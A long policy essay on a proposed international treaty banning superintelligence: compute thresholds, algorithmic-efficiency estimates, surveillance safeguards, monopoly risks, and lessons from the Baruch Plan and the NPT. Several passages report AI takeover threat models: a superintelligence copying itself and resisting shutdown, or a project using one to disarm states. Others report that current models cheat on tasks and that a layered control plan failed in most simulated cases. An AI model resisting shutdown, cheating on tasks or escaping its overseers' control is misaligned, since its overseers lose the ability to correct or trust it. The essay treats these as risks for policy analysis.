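In December 2025, a month after the draft appeared, its lead author, Aaron Scher, published MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He estimated how quickly the computation needed to match a known level of ability falls as newer models appear. This rate matters for a ban because a cheat could copy what others had already shown to be possible. The median across ability levels was a sixteenfold fall each year, and a weighted average gave sixtyfold. He expected a fall of about twentyfold over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it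 would be between twofold and 200-fold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay giving its author's own views, estimates a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. It shows how badly this method can go wrong with few data points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. Repeating that fivefold gain every month for a year would give an absurd improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

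| Yearly fall in computation | Estimate | 10^24 FLOP becomes 10^22 | Work of 16 chips fits on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues, using older data | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI newsletter | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI forecast | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |

Progress might be much slower under a ban, because many improvements help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over ten years with results for very small models, where the gain could be only twentyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 into 2,700-fold from methods that depend on scale and about 2.6-fold from methods that do not. The 2.6-fold gain is roughly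 9 per cent a year. If only that progress continued, it would take about fifty years to reduce the computation needed for a training run from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22.

Fifty years is almost certainly too long. The small-scale experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so their results may not hold for large models. A new method that works best at large scale would still help anyone training near the limit. According to Epoch AI's essay, much of the measured progress may come from better training data, which can keep improving while computation stays fixed. One technique, distillation, trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computation. The ban would leave today's large models running, and anyone can download many of them, so they could still be used for distillation.

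These figures don't show when home computers would become dangerous, because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence needs. Models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP are already in public use. If the dangerous level were a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, it would fall to the prohibited limit in 6.3 years if it dropped by a factor of three each year, or in 3.9 years if it dropped by a factor of six.

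### Restricting research or watching more computers

Governments could respond by lowering the limits and searching for ever smaller sets of chips, or by stopping the research that makes small sets powerful. If they did neither, the ban would gradually stop working. Scher and colleagues chose to restrict research because they doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft protects the privacy of computer owners but puts the burden on AI researchers.

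Monitoring could also spread from training AI to using it. If an existing model became good enough to do AI research largely by itself, inspectors would need to know what people were asking it to do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would take more invasive controls. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously have this ability, but that judgement becomes less safe with each new generation. This is a serious problem for supporters who would rather delay a ban, because a later one would probably require more monitoring.

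On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that limits on AI research need be no more invasive to the average person than controls on nuclear weapons technology, so long as the world stops now. This is true under the draft's opening rules, since nobody would need permission to own a computer, use a chatbot or train a small model. It may not stay true. Nuclear inspectors can watch the same materials for decades, because a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it always did, but the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling threefold every year. Inspectors under a ban could keep their limits only as long as the research restrictions prevented that fall. The comparison is also less reassuring for researchers, because governments did most nuclear weapons research in their own secret laboratories, while much AI research takes place in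 companies and universities that are used to publishing it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from common materials. A few willing people could cause disaster, so the police would have to stop nearly every attempt. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, and software that alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour.

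Bostrom does not recommend building this system now. He argues that a vulnerable world would give people a reason to want much stronger policing and global governance, but that other reasons could outweigh it. He warns that such a system could make tyranny easier and more lasting, and that creating the means for totalitarian control is risky even if nobody intends to use them. If governments did build one, he suggests that they require several independent parties to consent before it could operate, and give officials only the information they need.

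Superintelligence would resemble Bostrom's homemade bomb only if people could build it with ordinary equipment. Today it would take a large data centre, if anyone can build it at all. His argument therefore describes what governments might feel driven to do if the research restrictions failed.

Three of OpenAI's leaders drew a stronger conclusion in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023). They wrote that stopping superintelligence "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. They noted that the cost of building it was falling each year and the number of builders was growing. OpenAI was one of those builders, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The leaders also proposed an international authority to inspect and audit the largest projects, and said that tracking computation and energy use could help a great deal, so they thought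 large projects could be monitored. The draft's research restrictions are meant to stop the fall in cost that worried them.

### Safeguards against abuse

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse centralised chips, the monitoring of training runs and records on researchers. They say narrow powers, control by several countries and transparency would reduce the danger, but the articles include these safeguards only in part. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people. This shows that such monitoring is possible, but it will do little to reassure people who think governments already watch too much.

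The most promising technical safeguards reveal little about what people do with their chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could fit slow cables that let a data centre run a chatbot but not train a new one, without reading any conversations. Checks built into the chips could one day report that no forbidden training had taken place and disclose nothing else. Scher and colleagues expect versions that could resist a government's tampering to take two to five years to develop, and more time to reach chips already in use. Until then, inspectors would need physical access. On-chip checks also carry a risk, because the draft allows a remote switch that lets the Council disable chips.

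Narrow legal powers would help most if they were hard to widen. According to the draft's notes, the 16-chip limit may have to fall to eight, and the two founders could lower it further without the consent of other countries. A treaty could instead set a minimum that only a vote of all the parties could change. That would keep inspectors away from small machines, but the limit might be lowered too late if research made those machines dangerous. A treaty could also forbid governments to use information collected under it for ordinary policing or politics, but the draft has no such rule. Its protection for whistleblowers covers people who report breaches of the agreement or threats of human extinction, so an official who revealed that the police were using interview records against dissidents might not be protected.

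The draft doesn't require a judge's approval for any search or interview and leaves that question to national law. Warrants are compatible with international inspection; the American law that carries out the chemical weapons ban requires one when a company refuses entry. A court would have to act quickly, because the draft allows only 24 hours before a challenge inspection. But a warrant protects people only if judges can refuse it. In China, where the courts answer to the Communist Party, a warrant requirement would offer much less protection, so the treaty could produce very different levels of surveillance in its two leading members.

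Slow cables and on-chip checks would do little to protect a researcher who needs only a laptop and a few colleagues. She would need a clear list of forbidden topics, a lawyer at her interview and a court that could overturn a decision. The draft lets researchers ask the technical body whether a topic is allowed, but gives them no right of appeal. It also leaves the list of topics open, because a fixed list would encourage people to look for routes to superintelligence that it didn't cover.

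## Who holds power after a ban, and who holds it without one

Supporters of a ban want the monitoring to be temporary. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition only until scientists agree that the technology is safe and the public accepts it. The MIRI draft outlines a possible path that ends in the "safe implementation of superintelligence". Somebody would have to do the research that leads there, and Dean Ball argues that whoever did it would gain a dangerous monopoly. Supporters reply that a race to superintelligence would put far more power into far fewer hands.

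### From a ban to a monopoly

In his debate with Max Tegmark on Shapira's podcast, Ball imagined a law that permitted GPT-6, the next model in OpenAI's series, but banned GPT-7 as too frightening. He then reasoned as follows:

1. Nobody can find out by theory alone whether superintelligence is safe. Researchers have to build it, or at least large parts of it, and test it in a confined setting.
2. Under a ban, only a specially approved group may do this.
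3. That group has a monopoly on the technology. If several governments run it together, it is a cartel.
4. Such a monopoly could be dangerous too.

A ban can bar everyone from building superintelligence. But if researchers can't judge superintelligence without building much of it, they could never reach the scientific consensus that is supposed to end such a ban. Supporters would then have to choose between a permanent ban and an exception for an approved group. They can avoid that choice if researchers can learn enough in other ways.

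Plenty of safety research doesn't require models stronger than today's. Scher and colleagues point out that developers still cannot stop users from tricking current models into giving forbidden answers, or stop the models from cheating on tasks. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Researchers could keep studying these models under a ban.

Theory can also reveal problems without anyone having to build a superintelligence. Tegmark told Shapira that he and three graduate students at MIT had studied a popular plan for controlling superintelligence, in which people supervise an AI that supervises a stronger one, and so on. By his account, control failed 92 per cent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario.

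However, finding a flaw in a plan is easier than showing that the plan will work. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in very advanced systems, when humanity could no longer recover from a failure. They also write that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. Both points support Ball's first step, but if the only conclusive test could kill everyone, Scher and colleagues would rather wait, possibly for decades, than let an approved group run it.

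### Standards instead of an exclusive builder

Tegmark replied to Ball that safety standards don't require restricting AI development to a single builder. Under the drug-style licensing he proposed, any company could apply for approval. The standards would specify the harms to prevent, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and each company would choose how to prevent them. Tegmark compared this to nuclear power, where a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor, but can choose any design that meets the limit.

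Tegmark's standards would avoid a legal monopoly, since every developer would face the same test, but for now probably no one could pass it. Engineers can calculate a reactor's risk because they understand the physics, and AI researchers have no comparable theory. Drug companies make up for gaps in theory by testing drugs on volunteers, but testing a superintelligence might itself cause a disaster. Tegmark would accept a standard that stops everyone for now, because he wants a company that cannot make its case to go away until it can.

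The standards would also leave part of Ball's problem unsolved, because they test only whether a company can control its system. A company that passed would have a controlled superintelligence, perhaps years before anyone else, and its owners could use it to dominate everyone without one. To prevent this, the standards would need rules about power as well as accidents.

Ball replied that regulators rarely ask a company to prove that something will never happen. The American aviation authority, for example, checks parts and procedures against detailed technical standards, but no such standards exist yet for general-purpose AI. He would build them gradually from experience.

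Ball also warned that early rules are hard to change. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines based on trials in large groups of people. He argued that many diseases now seem to need treatments tailored to individual patients, but that the people who run the large trials have an interest in keeping that system.

One of Ball's examples supports Tegmark's case. Ball said he would not support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but the law's results would not worry him. He would worry about a panel of union representatives and other interest groups deciding whether a model might put people out of work. So a narrow regulator would not worry him much, and Tegmark offered to start with a single requirement, that companies show a system will not overthrow the US government. The two men mainly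 disagree about whether politicians would keep the requirement that narrow.

In the debate, Ball said licensing could make tyranny more likely. He described a state in which a few people control a "tool of violence", a middle class lives off legal privileges and most people have little say. Licences could contribute to this by protecting established firms from new competitors. But even privileged licensed firms would hold less concentrated power than a single group with the only superintelligence.

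### A ban on everyone, or one joint project

Ball's cartel closely resembles a proposal that some supporters of a ban had already published. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that only one institution in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits among themselves. Companies could still make narrow AI systems. The paper does not address whether governments would agree to the moratorium or which laws could enforce it.

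*Taking control* (2023) presents the same consortium as the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at all cognitive tasks. Researchers with security clearances would work in closed facilities on an isolated network. A worldwide cap on computation would let them study how to control powerful systems without racing competitors. They could develop AI further once world leaders and AI experts judged it safe. The United States had already proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear technology in 1946.

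Ball's charge fits this plan. The consortium would be exclusive by design, and a country that stayed outside would lose the right to build advanced AI without gaining a share of the benefits. *Taking control* also calls for democratic oversight, but secrecy on this scale would make it hard for voters or parliaments to find out what the consortium was doing. A defender could reply that a group of governments watching each other is safer than one company or country that wins a race. The defender may be right, but would still be accepting a monopoly and disputing only who should own it.

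Article I of the MIRI draft prohibits every party, including governments, from developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mention the consortium as one of several rival plans and reject them all, because nobody, including regulators, knows how to give an advanced AI human values. Ball's second step fails because nobody may lawfully own a superintelligence while the ban lasts.

His problem could return when the ban ends. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting it:

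- a field of safety research that has solved problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power.

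A project that the whole world monitors could still belong to one country or company, because the draft does not settle who would own it or who could give orders to the finished system. The draft also has no article on ending the ban. The agreement has unlimited duration, and only the Council can amend it. The United States and China would therefore decide when to lift the restrictions, and either could keep them in place indefinitely. They would also be in a strong position to decide who built the first superintelligence. The years of delay would give other countries time to negotiate a fairer arrangement, but the draft does not oblige the two founders to accept one.

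Another weak point is that the technical body can exempt training runs above the prohibited level, for instance for safety evaluations. These exemptions would not make superintelligence legal, but repeated ones could give one approved laboratory much stronger models than anyone else could train. A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring all parties to vote on each large exemption, or by giving them all access to the results.

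Checks on governments might also be weaker than checks on companies. At sensitive sites, such as military data centres, the draft lets the technical body rely more on automated methods and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues say these sites would still need checking, and recognise that other countries might think the arrangement unfair. A ban that applies to everyone prevents a government monopoly only if inspectors can find a government's secret project.

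Even a perfectly enforced ban would help those who are already ahead. The owners of today's largest models could keep selling access to them, while a newcomer could not train a rival of the same size. Free, downloadable models would limit this advantage. Countries hoping to build their own chip industry would need both founders' consent to import chipmaking machines, even from another member. The founders could also cap world production of AI chips.

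If the ban collapsed, the states with the most chips would have a head start. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves if they suspected a secret project elsewhere.

### Who would rule without a ban

Supporters say these dangers should be compared with what would probably happen without a ban. Scher and colleagues expect a greater risk of authoritarian rule without the draft than with it. They argue that, on the present course, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company could control it, they say, power would rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". They do not show how they reached this figure, which presumably refers to the few executives who could give the system orders.

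Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes in *AGI and World Government* (2026) how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. It assumes that the developers can make the AI do what they want. They must then decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If AGI can improve AI very quickly, the project soon has superintelligence while others have nothing similar. The project might then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The board could share its power, but nobody could force it to.

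How far this goes depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project can achieve without outside suppliers. Forethought is unsure about all three but treats the outcome as a serious possibility. It also considers a company the least likely kind of project to become a world government. A company's own government has far more force, can monitor its work and can take it over. This makes it less likely that a few executives would end up in charge, although a president or a small committee might take their place.

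A project run by one government would be harder to stop, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts essential for making chips. They would be less likely to stop a joint project by several governments, which could have more military force, control the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer rivals outside. The joint project is therefore the most likely of the three to become a world government. Forethought still prefers it, because the members could resist if one of them became authoritarian.

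Forethought would limit membership to democracies, partly because it doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy. It also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. The arithmetic is right, but billions of people would still be left without representation.

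Each country's share of the votes in the project would be fixed, so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Votes would also be weighted, because one vote per country would give each of around 100 small states at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights could become badly out of proportion later.

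Two other features are meant to keep the power temporary and limited. Members would agree to renegotiate the arrangement after a set number of years, as the countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat did. The project would also give outside countries large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, since they might otherwise steal the technology, cut corners on safety or attack.

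The expiry date and the promises to outsiders are weakest when countries would need them most. A project that could disarm every state could ignore both, because no court would be strong enough to enforce them the way courts enforce the end of a lease. Every country might keep its legal sovereignty and still have almost no practical autonomy.

Forethought describes the note as work in progress and holds its conclusions weakly. It argues that the risk of an accidental world government makes these features more attractive, but does not claim that they are best overall.

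### Could a ban protect sovereignty?

Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary, argues that a ban would protect sovereignty. The Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, published his paper *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* in June 2026. He writes that a nuclear weapon is a tool, whereas a superintelligence could improve and copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. He expects that no government could control it and that it would "strip all states of their sovereignty". The British government wants to secure the country's "AI sovereignty", and Browne replies that this requires keeping humans in control of AI. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban.

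Browne mainly means practical autonomy, since a superintelligence would not repeal any state's legal sovereignty. If he is right about the danger, even a country with no vote on the Council would be better off under the MIRI draft than with no ban.

Browne's argument does not justify the two-country Council, though, because a treaty with a larger council could offer the same protection if it held. He does not discuss who would run a global ban or what would happen to a state that refused to join. He calls prohibition a "sure-shot way" to keep people in control. That is too confident, because a ban works only if it also stops secret projects and states that have not joined.

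### How the answer depends on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues' warning about a few rulers assumes that somebody can control superintelligence, while Browne assumes that nobody can. Supporters of a ban can use both to argue that any person or group who controlled superintelligence would rule everyone else, and that every state would lose if nobody controlled it. A critic who rejects both conclusions has to deny that superintelligence is near, or that it would be powerful enough to overcome all opposition.

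In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 per cent or more. He doubts that it would be decisive, at least quickly, because intelligence alone does not provide factories or access to the physical world. Armed forces also replace equipment slowly, and some American nuclear submarines will stay in service until the 2050s. He also expected a shortage of computing power to slow automated AI research for at least five years.

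These are good reasons to doubt an overnight takeover, but weaker reasons to doubt one that takes ten years, especially if a government with an army already runs the project. Ball also thinks AI is unlikely to turn against humanity, because an AI seeking resources would do better by creating wealth, as successful companies do. This might be true while the AI still needed people to trade with, but it would be less convincing if machines could do all the work.

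| If superintelligence is | Who holds power without a ban | What this means for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Near, decisive and controllable | A few executives or officials, or one coalition | Even a ban run by two rival states spreads power more widely |
| Near, decisive and uncontrollable | No human being | A ban protects every state, including those with no vote |
| Near but not decisive | Leading firms and states, with rivals that can still resist | The ban itself could concentrate power more than the technology would |
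| Far off | Much the same governments and firms as today | Countries bear the costs for decades before the ban prevents anything |

In the debate on Shapira's podcast, Ball put the chance that AI would seize control and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if governments did nothing. Even if Ball is right, AI that remains under human control could still leave power concentrated in a few hands.

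Ball shares that concern. He told 80,000 Hours that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us", and he compared it with South Korea, where a few dozen families own much of the economy. His preferred remedy is open AI models, which anyone can download and run, though he admits they might be a bad idea. Open models could spread power if many people had systems about as good as the best, but they would help much less if the first superintelligence gave its owner a decisive lead. The MIRI draft would prevent new open models above its training limit, so it would block Ball's remedy in the situation where it might work.

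Governments have to decide on a ban before they know which of the table's scenarios they face. Ball thinks 60 or 70 per cent confidence about the future is too little to justify policies that affect so many people, and he fears that early rules would lock in a bad outcome. Browne thinks humanity would get no second chance after building something it could not control. A mistaken ban would be easier to reverse than defeat in a war against a superintelligence, but under the MIRI draft, both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to reverse it.

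## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an authority that would have owned the technology

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States proposed a nuclear version of the "global governmental cartel" that Dean Ball fears. An international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would have owned or managed every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. It would have controlled the world's uranium, run the largest reactors and had the sole right to study nuclear explosives. Few serious arms-control proposals have come closer to what critics expect a ban on superintelligence to create. Governments discussed the plan for half a year but never created the authority.

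### Why inspectors would not be enough

The idea came from five consultants whom a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed in January 1946. Their leader was David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, and their best-known member was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants started from the obvious plan of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check compliance, but they unanimously gave it up after several weeks.

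The consultants' main reason was that nuclear power and nuclear bombs need much the same mines, plants and reactors. If states could lawfully own all of these, inspectors would have to judge what each government meant to do with them. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers they were checking, because they could not look for a factory that used a process they did not know about. The consultants doubted that an agency with only policing duties would attract such people or keep up with the science.

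Inspection on this scale would also be very intrusive. By one estimate, a single plant for separating bomb-grade uranium would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, probably including students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. They thought a government that believed its rival was cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

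The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from states altogether. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what its owner intends. The consultants hoped that an Authority in full control of raw materials would not need elaborate inspections of anything else.

Critics of an AI ban tend to fear that it would bring both monopoly and mass surveillance. Barnard and colleagues saw these as alternatives and chose more monopoly to get less surveillance.

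Their plan depended on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and that rich deposits occur in relatively few places. If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, they wrote, control would be vastly more difficult. AI chips are the equivalent of uranium in the MIRI draft, but research keeps reducing the number of chips a given task needs.

The consultants tried to keep the monopoly narrow by limiting it to four kinds of work they classed as dangerous: mining and refining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium, and research on explosives. States and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical research and some power generation. Even so, about half of all nuclear power would have come from the Authority's own reactors, because those reactors would have to make the fuel for the others.

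The line between safe and dangerous relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing reactor fuel with a material that would make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode can teach about technologies such as AI, calls the reliance on it misguided. Without denaturing, the Authority would probably also have had to run or closely police most power reactors. Its remit might therefore have had to grow soon after it opened, even if nobody in charge wanted more power.

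The consultants refused to restrict research in general. They wrote that attempts to suppress inquiry lead to "Gestapo, inquisitions, wars". They wanted the Authority to lead the field and to encourage universities and companies to work in it. The MIRI draft, by contrast, bans some AI research everywhere and gives no international laboratory the right to continue it.

### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June, kept the Authority they had proposed but left more room for private companies in mining and added punishment for violations.

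Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for illegally having a bomb or bomb material, seizing the Authority's plants, interfering with its work, or running dangerous projects without its licence. But under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could veto action against an offender. Baruch proposed keeping the veto on all other matters, but said that on atomic energy there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

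Barnard and colleagues had relied on a balance between states. They wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. Any UN guard would be little more than a token. A seizure would warn the other states, which would then protect themselves.

Several prominent Americans thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the Security Council veto. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that a veto could not protect a state that broke the treaty, because the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar criticisms, and Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto mattered little in practice. On this view, Baruch demanded a large legal concession from Moscow for very little extra security. The MIRI draft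 is closer to Wallace's position, since its two founding states keep their vetoes and any party may use force on its own.

### How the Authority would have worked

Neither American text says how the Authority itself would vote. The consultants suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee it much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. Baruch's plan would have pooled authority over punishment, because other states could have punished a great power over its objection. The MIRI draft never lets other states do this to the United States or China.

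The Authority's own staff would have carried out inspections, with access to any site that used its fuel. Baruch wanted all the Authority's qualified representatives to have free entry and exit. For other suspected sites, Barnard and colleagues proposed that the Authority first convince an outside body, such as the International Court, which could then ask the state to let inspectors in. They thought this would affect sovereignty little enough to be practical, but did not explain what would happen if the state refused.

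The plan also left enforcement unresolved. The Authority would have had no army, and Baruch called for swift punishment without saying who would carry it out.

According to both texts, the boundary between dangerous and safe work was likely to move as science advanced. The consultants recognised that some changes might need the approval of each state, some only that of a UN body, and some only a decision by the Authority. They left the negotiators to decide which changes needed which approval. A government that accepted the plan in principle could not yet know whether others could later enlarge the monopoly without its consent.

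Neither text provided a way to leave. A state that wanted to withdraw might have had the Authority's mines and reactors on its soil, and Baruch listed seizing them as a crime. The state would probably have had to abandon most of its nuclear industry or risk punishment. The MIRI draft does give countries a legal procedure for leaving, though they must surrender or disable their larger chip clusters.

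The last of the six questions, whether the powers grew, has no answer, since the Authority never had any.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival proposal on 19 June. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), described it in a telegram as an agreement to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and to destroy existing stocks. Gromyko wanted prohibition to come first, whereas Baruch wanted control before disarmament. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, states would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violations under their own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would oversee information-sharing and compliance, and the veto would remain.

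The Soviet counterproposal would have required the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, to destroy them within three months and then rely on Soviet courts to punish Soviet cheating. But the proposal protected legal sovereignty almost completely, since no outside body could have punished a great power without its consent.

On 24 July Gromyko said that the Soviet Union would not accept the American plan. *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a one-sided, pro-Soviet account by Nuremberg Media, gives the objection that the Authority would decide by majority, outside the Security Council's control, and that the United States clearly had the majority. This fear was reasonable, since ten of the Commission's twelve members eventually voted for Baruch's proposals.

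The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly in October that the plan was a device for keeping the American atomic monopoly. The order of its steps gave him some grounds. The Authority would first survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States would stop making bombs only after the control system was working and punishments were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned what uranium the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the plan, having given up very little. Wallace compared it to asking Moscow to show its only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

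The consultants had offered this imbalance to Washington as a reassurance, writing that if the effort collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". The plan would eventually have bound every state equally, but until then the Soviet Union would have been at a disadvantage and had to decide whether to trust the strongest state.

The Soviet position shifted a little, as the historian David Holloway describes from Stalin's papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a new point calling for permanent international control and special inspection bodies. These bodies would sit within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and would not own anything.

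In December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for the report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the Council never adopted it and instead asked the Commission for another report in March 1947.

### Why it failed

ControlAI, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, says in *Cold War to Code War* that the Baruch Plan's failure showed countries' resistance to giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be in humanity's interest. Stalin's opposition to foreign inspectors on Soviet soil fits this interpretation, but he also had a military reason to oppose them. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to what it saw as a threat to its existence.

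Other historians doubt that the two sides were sincere. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Holloway warns that Stalin's close attention to the talks does not mean he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko had some interest in spreading the blame, but the crash programme supports his claim that Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

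The American consultants seem to have believed in their plan, but Baruch's motives are more disputed. The historian Shane Maddock describes Baruch's version as an "obvious propaganda ploy", while others think he offered the most he believed the United States could safely concede. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost hope and was continuing the talks for their propaganda value.

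The American monopoly also made compromise seem less urgent. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring and disputes over Eastern Europe, Germany and Iran were also destroying what trust remained from the war.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. Their account rests mostly on American records, because historians have written less about the Soviet side, but Holloway's evidence from Moscow supports their conclusion.

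If so, the episode is weaker evidence about central authority than it first appears. The Soviet alternative, which would have created almost no authority above states, also failed. States' refusal of the centralised design shows how hard such a design is to adopt, but Washington and Moscow might have refused any design in 1946. The Authority was never set up, so nobody learned whether it would have abused its monopoly or given it up when asked.

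The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies lead in AI and already use it throughout the economy. They also expect compliance with an AI agreement to be harder to verify. A ban on superintelligence might be easier to negotiate in one respect, because nobody yet has a superintelligence to give up. Baruch was asking other countries to trust the only state with the bomb until it gave the bomb up. Under a ban, the leading AI countries would still have an advantage in chips and expertise, so the order in which each side made concessions would matter again.

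The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952. The blogger Signore Galilei, in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Governments eventually settled for a much weaker agency, founded in 1957, which came to inspect nuclear plants that states still owned. Lilienthal's consultants had dismissed a similar arrangement as hopeless.

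## The nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspectors

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. At first it mainly promoted nuclear power, but its inspectors became much more important after the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 1970. Most of the world's governments have since agreed to let them check that nuclear material isn't going into bombs. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can cite this regime as evidence that countries can hold back a dangerous technology without a world government, while critics can cite it as evidence that a ban lets some states have the technology and forbids it to others.

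### The bargain of 1968

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a bomb since then.

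The two groups then exchange promises:

- The non-nuclear states will not make or acquire nuclear weapons, and will accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.
- The five will not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state to make them.
- Every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology will help the others.
- Every party will negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming.

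Inspectors can check whether a country is keeping its promise not to build a bomb, but a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith is much harder to check. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and names no body to decide whether the five recognised nuclear states are keeping that promise.

A country without a bomb could still have good reasons to sign. It gave up an option it might never have used, and its neighbours did the same. It also gained easier access to reactors and fuel, because every party promised not to sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards covered the material. That rule puts pressure on countries outside the treaty, but unlike the MIRI draft, the treaty does not permit members to attack them. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

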